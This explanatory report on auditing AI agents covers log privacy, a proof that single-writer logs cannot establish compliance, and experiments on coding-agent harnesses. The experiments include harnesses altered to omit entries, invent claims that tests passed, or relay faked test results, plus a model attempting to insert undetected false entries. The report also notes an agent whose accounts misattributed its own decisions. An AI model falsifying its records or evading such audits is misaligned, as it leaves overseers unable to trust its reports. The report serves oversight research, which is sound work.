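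A more limited register could build on Carleton's design, though he doesn't propose one for governments. In his design, each customer of an agent platform gets its own issuer, which signs statements for all of that customer's agents. A service decides once whether to trust the issuer, and each agent has an identifier that the platform never assigns to another. A public register could list the companies responsible for issuers but not the agents. Karim's lawyer would find the responsible company there and ask a court to order it to identify the deployer. The government wouldn't receive a list of who uses which agent, though it could still exclude a company.

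### What compulsory logs reveal

A log can expose someone's private life even if it contains no messages. If Dana used an assistant for a year, the minimum fields would show each service it contacted for her and when. Her employer, or a thief, could learn a great deal from visits to a fertility clinic's booking page, a divorce lawyer's calendar and a job site. An agent's log reveals more than an ordinary website's log because one assistant handles matters that people used to spread across many services.

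In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that required telephone and internet companies to keep details of everyone's communications, though not their contents, for between six months and two years. The court accepted that the records could help fight serious crime, but found that the law went too far because it covered people with no connection to any crime and placed too few limits on access. A duty to log everything that every personal agent does could be struck down for similar reasons.

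The AI Act avoids much of this problem by requiring logs only for high-risk systems and leaving them with companies until an authority gives reasons for requesting them. Even so, a recruitment agent's logs would contain details about thousands of applicants. If they also recorded how people supervise the agent, as *The Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes, they would document each recruiter's work in detail, and an employer could use them to judge how fast recruiters read.

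The adopted task force draft has to balance the same interests. It tells deployments to limit personal data in tokens and to prefer narrow tokens, which make it harder to link a person's activities across services. It also recommends that services log a token's identifier or a scrambled code computed from it, so that someone who steals the log can't use the tokens. But auditors need "stable, verifiable identifiers" to follow a task from one service to the next, and the same identifiers let anyone with several logs follow Dana. Strictly limiting who can combine the logs would protect her better than removing the identifiers, which would also make it harder to trace an agent that harmed someone.

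Requiring an independent party to write the log also raises a privacy problem. Giving a regulator or another company a full copy of each log would make it harder for a deployer to rewrite the record, but the information could then leak from a second place. A copy that leaves out the applications themselves would limit that risk, and Karim could still ask a court to compare it with the employer's full log.

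## Why a record written by one party cannot prove compliance

Suppose Karim sues, and the employer tells the court that a recruiter reviewed every rejection. It produces the recruitment agent's log, in which each rejection has a recruiter's name beside it and every signature is valid. If the employer's own software wrote the whole log, the court still can't tell whether the log leaves out rejections that no recruiter reviewed.

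Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better signatures can't remove this doubt. The proof needs a precise claim to work on. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
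- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. The approach comes from professional auditing, where auditors check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept a job.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if every recorded action met the policy and there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record. An honest firm with poor records can therefore get the same verdict as a firm that hid a violation.

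### Four emails in March

Zhao illustrates the method with a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. Zhao made up the records for teaching and ran no agent. The firm says "a person approves every external email". To make this claim auditable, Zhao limits it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, and to version 3 of a policy called P-7.

Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the agent sends the email. The grant must include the recipient and the attachment's hash, which changes if the file does. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together.

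The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs grants of access, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries.

| Email | Agent's log | Other logs | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names grant g-5531 | The grant and the delivery match the agent's entry | Met P-7 |
| tx-23 | Shows a confirmation in the chat window, but no grant | The gateway delivered the email; the grant log is complete and has no grant for it | Violated P-7 |
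| tx-31 | Names no grant and lacks the number that links entries | The grant log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | Has no entry, although the log's signatures verify | The gateway delivered the email; the server has no matching grant | Undecidable |

For tx-19, the authorization server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15. The gateway computed the attachment's hash itself, and that hash matched the one in the grant. These records show that this email complied, but supporting the claim about March would require the same match for every other delivery.

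The agent sent tx-23 to a press address after somebody confirmed it in the agent's chat window. P-7 requires a grant, and a click in the agent's own window isn't one. This email alone contradicts the March claim, provided the grant log is complete for the whole period in which somebody could have approved a suitable grant. It doesn't show that the user never meant to send the email, or who is legally responsible.

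The grant log for the hour of tx-31 disappeared when the firm moved its storage. Zhao argues that an auditor would be wrong to report a violation, because a grant may have existed. The lost log is a separate failure of record-keeping. This gives firms an incentive to lose logs, since losing the right hour can turn a violation into an undecidable case. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record is incomplete, but doesn't answer the question.

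The fourth email came from the agent's account, which people could also use. The agent may have sent it by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent it. The email violated P-7 if the agent sent it, but the claim doesn't cover it if a person did. The auditor could tell whether the agent or a person sent it if the gateway also recorded which program sent each email.

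### The two-worlds proof

Zhao calls a rule "sound" if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. The central proof compares two possible histories of the same month:

1. In world 1, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. The claim is true.
2. In world 2, the agent sends a and b and also sends c, which has no grant. It leaves c out of its log. The claim is false.
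3. The agent's log is identical in both worlds.
4. A rule that reads only this log must therefore return the same verdict in both.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in world 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in world 1, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

More detailed entries for a and b would not help, because they would be equally detailed in both worlds. A second record of the same actions would help if it were kept by someone the audited party does not control. For example, if the mail gateway records c, the two worlds produce different records.

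The second writer has to cover every route by which a violation could occur. A mail gateway's records can't show that the agent never sent documents outside the firm if the agent could also upload them to a file-sharing site. Approvals need a second record too, because if only the agent's side recorded that a person approved an email, the records could be identical even if nobody had. The second record also needs enough detail. Zhao points out that the minimum audit fields in Kasselman and colleagues' draft include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so they couldn't establish that a person approved a particular recipient.

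Disproving a claim of compliance is much easier than proving it. Suppose the gateway shows that the agent sent email c, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it. If those records are accurate, the claim is false, no matter how many other emails are missing.

The same limit appears in earlier work on networks of computers that may fail or send false information. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* defines a computer as detectably faulty if its behaviour towards correct computers could not have come from a correct one. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that eventually detects a fault if at least one correct computer observes its effects. In Zhao's example, the gateway serves as that correct computer.

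A rule that is never allowed to be wrong is stricter than an ordinary audit. Financial auditors work from samples and accept some risk of error, a part of their practice that Zhao leaves out. A log with one writer can therefore be evidence of compliance without proving it. Its weight depends on how likely the writer was to record its own violations. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a firm broke its policy in March, and that a firm in breach would have kept the violation out of its log half the time. A clean log then lowers the chance to about 5%. If a firm in breach would always have kept the violation out, the chance stays at 10%.

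### What hash chains and signatures protect

Many products answer doubts about logs with cryptography. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry at position i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means that the two pieces are joined. If somebody edits the second entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A signature shows which key signed the entries, but an operator that holds the key can still rewrite its log and sign it again. An outside party can expose this if it holds a checkpoint, a copy of an earlier hash that the rewritten chain would no longer match.

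These methods protect a log's integrity, which means that nobody has changed an entry since the system wrote it. They don't ensure completeness, which means that the log contains every relevant event. If the agent never writes an entry for email c, the entries for a and b still form a valid chain, the signature is genuine and the outside checkpoint matches. All three would be the same in world 1. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal the omission if the audited party assigns the numbers, because it can number the entries for a and b as 1 and 2.

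The method in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) protects only entries that the logging machine wrote before an attacker took it over. Kelsey himself warned, in an email that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a system in which the logger can be completely untrusted, but a separate program must submit each event correctly and pass the logger's signed commitment to auditors. After that, the logger can't hide the event without risking detection, but the system doesn't protect events that were never submitted.

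Recent designs for agents have the same limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that stores checkpoints on a public blockchain. In tests, the system caught every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different people different versions of the log. It explicitly does not aim to guarantee completeness.

Entries can also go missing without intent to deceive. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft 365 Copilot reportedly let users open and summarise files without creating an audit entry until Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025. A hash chain over that log would not have revealed the missing entries.

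*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) measured such losses in a further test of Oathpost. One database setting confirms an entry before saving it to disk. With that setting, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that client programs had already received, at least one in each of five runs. Every chain still passed verification because the missing entries were at the end. With a safer setting, Shaw found no missing decisions in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, despite crashes, network failures and full disks. Shaw could count the losses only because a separate program kept its own list of the requests and answers.

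*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes making omissions visible by having witnesses outside the agents' reach number every model call, tool call, message between agents, memory write and delegation. If somebody deleted the record of tool call 57, the jump from 56 to 58 would expose the deletion. This can establish completeness only for the channels the witnesses cover. It is compatible with Zhao's proof because the witnesses act as second writers. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested real agent software, also found a large difference between records with one writer and records with two.

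### When the records are wrong

Zhao's model assumes that the audited party may leave out actions but never records one it didn't take. The proof that a single log can't support a claim doesn't need this assumption, since invented entries would only make the log less reliable. The proof that one exception contradicts a claim may depend on the assumption.

Several people could use the agent's account, so the gateway's log alone doesn't establish that the agent sent the email tx-23. That attribution depends on the agent's own entry. A firm has little reason to invent evidence against itself, but the team that runs the agent might blame it for an email that an employee leaked, and the March claim would then receive the wrong verdict.

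Honest software can also record things that didn't happen. In Shaw's main tests, Oathpost logged 287 decisions that never reached the program that requested them. Another 4,548, or 3.6% of all decisions, arrived after that program's two-second deadline. If the program blocks actions that aren't approved in time, the log may contain permission for an action that the agent never took. An entry that allows a refund therefore doesn't prove that anybody paid it, and an auditor would need a record from the payment system to show that.

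The model also assumes that the second writer accurately records whatever passes through it. Small faults can break this assumption. In tx-19, only four seconds separate the approval from the delivery. If the authorization server's clock ran five seconds slow, the agent sent the email before anybody approved it. The auditor would then clear an email that violated P-7.

A second writer may also see only part of an action. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because its readings might be incomplete. In 74 cases, the reading stopped at exactly the tool's limit of about 8 megabytes. A mail gateway with the same limit would compute a correct hash for the first 8 megabytes of a larger attachment and miss any change beyond that. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record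 to state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

### When the same firm runs the gateway

In Zhao's example, the identity team supplies the grant log and the IT department supplies the gateway's log. Both work for the firm that makes the claim, and nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint for the agent's log. Zhao defines the audited party as the agent and the team that runs it, so the other teams count as independent. Whether they are independent enough depends on whether the person checking the claim is inside or outside the firm.

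The IT department can be a genuine second writer if a manager at the firm asks whether the team follows P-7, provided the team can't alter the gateway's log. But when the question comes from a client whose documents reached the press, the party under audit is the whole firm, which controls all three logs. In world 2, senior managers could tell the IT department to delete email c from the gateway's log as well. The client would again see the same records in both worlds, so no sound rule could return "supported".

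Part of the result still holds. If the firm's own records show an email without a grant, the client has good evidence of a violation. This is no longer strict proof, because the firm controls the grant log and could have lost or removed a valid grant, but the firm would have little reason to remove evidence in its favour.

Although all three teams answer to the same management, the client can reasonably trust three matching logs more than one. Faking a match would require several teams to cooperate, or someone with power over all of them to intervene, and each additional person involved might refuse or report it.

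Ghanem and Al-Bander grade this kind of independence from 0 to 3. An audit by a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, just above self-review. A separate organisation paid by the audited company gets 2, and one that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, gets 3. They also grade the evidence, where logs that the company can rewrite get 1, and how far the auditor's AI tools share components with the agent. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. In their analysis, an operator who rewrites such a log afterwards always escapes detection by an internal audit that relies on it.

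Sardianos and colleagues similarly argue that nothing inside a single organisation can defeat a dishonest record-keeper, but that records from other organisations can expose inconsistencies. For example, the recipient of email c has a copy on a mail server that the sender doesn't control. But an auditor who doesn't know that c exists has no reason to ask the recipient for it. Scattered outside records can therefore contradict a claim of compliance, but supporting one requires an outside party that sees and records every relevant email.

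An identity vendor such as Okta could be a second writer for a deployer's claims about its agents, as long as the deployer can't edit the vendor's log. The vendor couldn't be a second writer for claims about its own conduct, such as that its staff never issued a grant without the customer's approval. A company that supplies the agent and runs both the authorization server and the gateway has no second writer, even if it keeps several logs.

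### The other conditions for an audit

A second writer still has to record the right information. Zhao's paper builds on the framework in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which Zhao co-wrote. *Auditable Agents* divides auditability into five dimensions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

| Dimension | Question for the auditor | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
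| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database query but not what the agent asked for |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The log has no field for the approval that the policy requires |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that acted but not the one that gave it the task |
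| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Somebody can edit entries without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that appears nowhere in the relevant records, nobody can decide from those records whether the agent complied. Logging more events doesn't help if they all lack the field. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) extends the point to connections between events. Suppose one agent may read confidential documents about a merger and another may send messages to a trading desk. A log can show that both did only what they were allowed to do, without showing whether information from the documents reached the traders. Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether experts can settle such questions from different kinds of record, but has not reported results.

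Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability partly by the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. To calculate this share, an auditor must know how many relevant actions there were, which the log alone can't establish. They also use an integrity scale that rises from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed logs, but even a signed log may have only one writer.

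Nian and colleagues used the results of an automated scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, to assess how ready existing software is for audits. The scan reported 617 security findings and classified 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. The scan did not directly measure auditability. Nian and colleagues argue that software without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but none of the findings shows that a log was incomplete.

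The 617 findings from the six projects may also include many false alarms. When a later version of the same tool scanned the OpenClaw agent, an automated review dismissed 615 of the 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of those came from OpenClaw's decision to trust its extensions, so the error rate for the six projects could be quite different. In the six projects, the scan assigned its highest confidence level to 134 of the 617 findings.

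Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of the decision, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls. Users would hardly notice this, because a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Nian and colleagues developed all the tools behind these results, and they acknowledge that they have not done a complete audit of a working system.

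The 8.3-millisecond delay is small enough that speed is a weak excuse for not keeping signed records. But if a deployer runs Aegis on its own servers and holds the signing key, it is still the only party writing the record. The measured delay doesn't include the time it would take for an outside party to keep a second record.

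## Experiments on agent records with one writer and with two

A proof can establish that an auditor needs a second record of an agent's actions, but it takes experiments to measure how often readers miss a false record and how well comparing two records works on real software. *Hearsay* measured both on coding agents. Each agent had to find and fix a fault in a program while its harness wrote the record of the run. The researchers wrote down their procedures and predictions before each experiment and published the predictions that failed. Of 59 predictions for the later experiments, 45 held exactly as written.

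### What agent software records about itself

The researchers first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log to which the software only adds entries, and the other thirteen had no such log. One of the three also computed a checksum, a short code that changes if the log does, but the same software produced both the log and the checksum.

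A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company gave the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the other one partial credit. People checked only the audit's other findings, so this result depends on the two models' reading of the code. On those other findings, people agreed with the first model on 26 of 33, just below the 80% that the researchers had required. The audit left out Claude Code because its source isn't public, but *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all reload saved sessions without checking whether anybody has tampered with them.

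A hash chain would not have solved the problem. The researchers added one to the aider harness and then made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a claim that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. All 28 records passed the hash chain check, because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

SWE-agent, a widely used harness, lost information without any interference. It accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent, and 19 runs had at least one gap. SWE-agent had rejected nearly all of the missing calls, so they probably did no damage. But someone trying to work out why the agent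 changed course would not know about them. Of 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

Other researchers have found similar discrepancies. *Roller* (Valen Team, 2026) describes a system that captures the requests harnesses send to models. In 8 of 196 configurations, the requests contradicted the settings the researchers had chosen. In one case, they had chosen low reasoning effort but every request specified high. The agent still completed its task, so the outcome did not reveal the error. Agents' own accounts can be wrong too. In *ASPIRE* (2026), an agent documented the mathematical models it had built, and 9 of its 30 accounts disagreed with the execution logs about how it had arrived at a model's structure. In some, the agent credited a decision to an analysis it had run only afterwards.

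### How well readers detect a false record

The main experiments ran five harnesses on fourteen tasks, twice each, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks recreated failures from real software products, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding ability. The first 140 runs used Claude Sonnet 5, another 140 used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 runs on three of the harnesses used GPT-5.5.

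Three models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then read the records. They had to describe the agent's steps, identify the fault and judge whether somebody had altered the record. They also received the output of the failing test from before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written. People repeated parts of the exercise.

With the records, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek identified the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of the first 140 runs, respectively. With only the final code, none of them identified it in more than 17%.

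However, the models overestimated how good their evidence was. They had to quote the passages that supported their answers, and software then identified who had written each passage. Claude classed 87% of its quotations as something other than the agent's own words, but the true figure was 69%. Gemini put its share at 96% when it was 41%, and DeepSeek at 94% when it was 48%. An agent's statement that the tests passed is much weaker evidence than the test output. A company that asks a model how well the evidence supports the model's conclusions is therefore likely to get too favourable an answer.

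To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers copied 115 records and altered each copy in one place by removing an entry, rewriting one or adding one about something that never happened. They kept improving the alterations until Claude, shown both versions side by side, could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. DeepSeek did slightly better on the same test, choosing correctly 61% of the time. In the experiment itself, each reader saw only one version at a time.

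| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but raised far more false alarms. If one record in twenty were false, Gemini would flag about 44% of all records, and only about one flag in ten would be correct. Claude would flag 7% of records, and about a third of those flags would be correct, but it would miss half of the false records. The people in the test were volunteers who knew the researchers, and professional auditors might have done better.

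Missing entries were especially hard to notice. The researchers gave Claude and DeepSeek records in which aider had left out a reply, along with honest records of the same tasks, and asked whether each was a faithful account. Claude doubted 7 of the 14 incomplete records and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither model could tell the two kinds apart. However, Claude doubted all 14 records containing the sentence that aider had invented. That sentence described a test run for which the record contained no output, so an attentive reader had a reason to be suspicious.

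A stronger model would probably notice more of these contradictions, but a carefully removed entry may leave none. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tested how well models could find tampering in a harness's code instead of its records. Their accuracy ranged from 53.7% to 90.4%. Training a model for the task made it flag more code, but less selectively.

### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

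The researchers then added a second writer, a program outside the harness's control that kept its own ledger in two places. A logging proxy recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model. The sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent worked, recorded every program that started and every file that changed. Software compared this ledger with the harness's record as follows:

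1. It divided the record into units, such as a passage of the model's text, the arguments of a tool call or a tool's output.
2. An omission check searched the record for each unit in the ledger. If the record lacked one, the harness had left it out.
3. A reverse check searched the ledger for each unit in the record. If the ledger lacked one, somebody had added or rewritten it.
4. The reverse check skipped certain kinds of text that a harness legitimately writes for itself, under a short list of exemptions.

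The two checks found all 28 false records because the ledger contained the 14 replies that aider had left out and none of the 14 claims it had invented.

A harness could also deceive the model. In a further experiment, the researchers changed a failing test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The proxy logged the false result, as it did everything sent to the model. But the sandbox had logged the test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. A harness may also never carry out a command that the model requested, as *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) points out. A log of model traffic therefore can't establish what the agent did.

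The main tests again used records with a single alteration. This time the checks used each record alone, without the original, as an auditor would. The last column counts false alarms from the reverse check.

| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Later GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
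| DeepSeek runs on all five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exemptions; 37 with those named in advance |

The first row is the fairest test, because the researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions before any of the records existed. Zero false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. When the researchers compared each record with the ledger of a different task, the reverse check flagged every one, so the rules weren't too lenient to flag anything. The omission check flagged 15 of the 84 records, but those were SWE-agent records that really lacked tool calls.

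The later runs used the same rules, but the scoring needed a correction. The original script couldn't properly read the database where one harness, opencode, keeps its records, so it found only three of the eight omissions there. After the researchers decoded the database, the omission check found all eight. The check also flagged six unaltered records from another harness, cline, which shortens long files when it saves them.

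The result for the DeepSeek runs is less convincing because the researchers added some exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions named in advance, the reverse check wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms occurred because a run's final tool output never goes back to the model, so the proxy has no copy of it. Exempting that output removes these false alarms, but changes to it can then go undetected. In the first GPT-5.5 test, the one rewritten entry that the checks missed was a final output in which "failed" had been changed to "passed".

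The researchers also had a model that knew the rules try to add a false entry without being detected. The original check caught 65 of the model's 100 attempts. The researchers repaired the check after the first 50 attempts, and the new version caught all of the second 50, though a different attacker might find another gap.

Giving the model readers the ledger changed how often they identified the fault by two percentage points or less on the first 140 runs. The researchers didn't ask them to use the ledger to look for alterations, so the experiment can't show whether a model could have compared the ledger with the records itself. The software makes that comparison with little overhead. The proxy added a median delay of about one millisecond per model call, and the ledger took up about 2.8 times as much storage as the records.

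### Beyond short coding tasks

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments yet. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026), which *Hearsay* describes as the closest earlier work, examined whether an agent's records are enough to reconstruct a decision, but it used artificial records.

The tasks were also unusually easy to observe because each lasted a few minutes and the agent worked inside one sandbox. When Dana's assistant buys a ticket, the sale happens on the booking site's computers, where a ledger on the assistant's side can't record it.

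In the GPT-5.5 runs, the proxy was the sandbox's only exit. Companies often have less control over their agents' connections. In *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed four coding agents at one small deployment for 93 days. The agents' session records contained 6,775 requests to models, but the gateway had logged only 91. The rest ran on subscriptions with the agents' vendors and never passed through the gateway, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed 98.7% of the requests.

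Two records can disagree even when nobody has tampered with either. In a separate trace of 60 requests, Hou and colleagues found that the gateway had logged every request under the model MiniMax-M2.7, while the agent's record named Claude Sonnet 4.6. The records differed because the gateway had redirected the requests to another model. A mismatch should therefore start an investigation, but it doesn't by itself prove tampering.

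A second record also helps less if the same fault can damage both. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested whether the overlap between incomplete logs can be used to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Suppose one log has 80 actions, another has 75, and 60 appear in both. The second log recorded three quarters of the actions in the first, so it probably recorded three quarters of all actions, which makes the total about 100. Together the logs contain 95 different actions, so about five are missing from both.

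This reasoning fails if the logs lose the same entries. If an agent takes 100 actions and one outage erases the same 20 from both logs, the remaining 80 match perfectly and the estimated total is 80. Theodoro created such outages by simultaneously shutting down the programs that forwarded the two logs. The estimated range should have contained the true total in 95% of runs, but it did so in only 10 of 277. Adding evidence from the final state of the systems the agent had changed raised that to 269. Technical faults ruled out another 23 runs, and no one tampered with the logs. A deployer that keeps two logs should therefore avoid sending both through the same system.

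### If the operator rewrites the ledger

The outside ledger protects against a harness that falsifies its records, but not against a dishonest operator. In these experiments the researchers ran the sandbox and the ledger themselves, so the operator was honest. The harness could not change or delete rows in the ledger, but the database's owner could lift that restriction. An operator could therefore delete an embarrassing run from both the ledger and the harness's records, and the two would still match.

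The ledger's public timestamps only slightly limit an operator's ability to falsify it. An independent service attested that the latest row existed at a given time, so an auditor who requires a timestamp from the day of the run could catch an operator who rewrote the ledger months later. But an operator who falsified rows during the run would still get a valid timestamp for them.

Someone else therefore has to hold a copy. OpenAI supplies GPT-5.5 and can store customers' calls to it. The researchers retrieved its copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. The two checks gave the same results when run on OpenAI's copies. Nobody tried to rewrite the ledger in this test, but the exact match suggests that a later difference would be good evidence that somebody had rewritten it.

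The copies were less complete in the later runs, where OpenAI returned only 426 of the 584 calls (about 73%). All 426 matched the ledger, but there was no outside record to check the other 158 against. The researchers did not check any other provider.

An operator also has more power over these copies than the matching results suggest. OpenAI's *Delete chat completion* describes a command that lets customers delete a stored call, but only if they made the call with storage switched on. Customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud also have to switch storage on, according to Microsoft's *Stored completions*. An operator that controls the account could therefore delete a run from the ledger, the harness's records and OpenAI's storage, and the remaining records would still match.

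A provider would be a dependable witness only if it kept copies for as long as a dispute might last and the operator couldn't delete them. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *New "Chat Completions Logs" feature in API Platform* says the storage period is 30 days. If that is right, the copies would be kept for much less than the six months for which the EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems. A provider's copy also covers only what passed between the harness and the model, so it couldn't reveal that an operator had rewritten the sandbox's list of programs and files, or that the harness had reported a failed test to the model as passed.

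The model provider can't act as an outside witness when it also operates the agent. If Dana uses one of OpenAI's agents inside ChatGPT, OpenAI supplies the model, runs the agent and keeps the log. If she accuses the agent of ignoring her €400 limit, OpenAI's stored copies of the model calls can't independently confirm the log, because both come from OpenAI.

The coding agents that Hou and colleagues studied are a less extreme case. When a developer uses Claude Code on a subscription, Anthropic supplies both the harness and the model, but the harness saves its record on the developer's computer. Anthropic's copy of the calls could help an employer check whether the developer edited that record. But both records come from Anthropic, which is a problem if the employer suspects Anthropic's own software.

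A deployer that runs its own harness and buys the model from another company therefore has a potential second writer at very little cost. It loses this witness if it moves to a vendor that supplies both, or if it runs a downloadable model on its own computers, which keeps its prompts private but leaves no outside company with a copy of them. An assistant that runs entirely on Dana's own device also lacks a second writer. In all these cases, the best remaining witnesses are the services the agent contacted, such as the booking site, which can keep their own records of what it asked them to do.

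## What goes wrong when one operator holds the access or the logs

If one company supplies an agent, runs its gateway and keeps its log, customers have few other safeguards when the company makes a mistake, is breached or hides something. Several companies and one public institution have already left people in that position, though only some of the cases involve AI. The evidence is much stronger for some risks than for others.

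| Risk | How the harm arises | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mass exposure | A single theft reaches every customer whose access the operator holds | Documented, including for an AI product |
| Missing or withheld logs | Customers see only what the operator records and chooses to release | Documented, including for an AI product |
| Records people cannot contest | The operator uses its own records to accuse someone who cannot check them | Documented, but without AI agents |
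| Late discovery and disclosure | Outsiders wait for the operator to notice a problem and report it | Documented for AI agents in 2026 |
| Exclusion of rivals | The operator refuses or hinders competitors' agents | Documented for a shop, a forecast for operators that hold access for others |
| Surveillance | The operator exploits what the records reveal about people | The data exist, but the harm is mostly a forecast |
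| Lock-in | Leaving costs customers their history, settings or evidence | Partly documented, but nobody has measured it for agents |

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift, an AI sales chat agent from the software company Salesloft, is more useful when it can work with a firm's customer database, which many firms keep with Salesforce. Firms that wanted this connection approved an OAuth grant, and Drift held the resulting tokens so that it could work without anyone signing in again. Each firm's decision was reasonable, but together these decisions gave one vendor access to hundreds of customer databases.

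From 8 to 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy large volumes of data from those databases, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. One of the group's analysts told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, so the number that lost data may be lower. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains that Salesforce trusts these tokens, so a thief can get in without a password or a second login check and can keep that access for a long time. The stolen data included passwords and keys for other cloud services, so the damage could spread to systems that Drift never used.

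Central control also helped to stop the thefts. Wiz reports that Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens and removed the product from Salesforce's app marketplace. Google revoked the tokens for Drift's email connection, which the attackers had used to read a small number of mailboxes. These steps didn't require hundreds of firms to act one by one, but each customer still had to replace any other credentials the thieves might have found.

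Salesloft held the tokens but not all four powers, and Salesforce could cancel the tokens on its own. If Salesloft had also run the authorization server, customers would have had to rely on the breached company to shut the thieves out. The token vaults that Otsuka and colleagues describe carry a similar risk, because one theft can expose many customers' credentials.

### Fewer losses on average, but all at once

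Suppose 1,000 firms keep their agents' grants on their own systems, and each has a 1% chance per year of having them stolen. On average, 10 firms lose their grants each year (1,000 × 0.01). Now suppose a specialist holds the grants for all of them. Its better security lowers the chance of a theft to 0.5% per year, but a theft would expose every firm. The expected number of losses falls to 5 per year (1,000 × 0.005).

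| | Separate systems | One shared operator |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses per year | 10 firms | 5 firms |
| Most likely year | About 10 firms lose their grants | Nobody does |
| A very bad year | More than 20 firms, less than once in 600 years | All 1,000 firms, once in 200 years on average |

This assumes that thefts from separate firms are independent. Over 200 years, the separate firms would suffer about 2,000 losses, while the shared operator's customers would suffer about 1,000, probably all on the same day.

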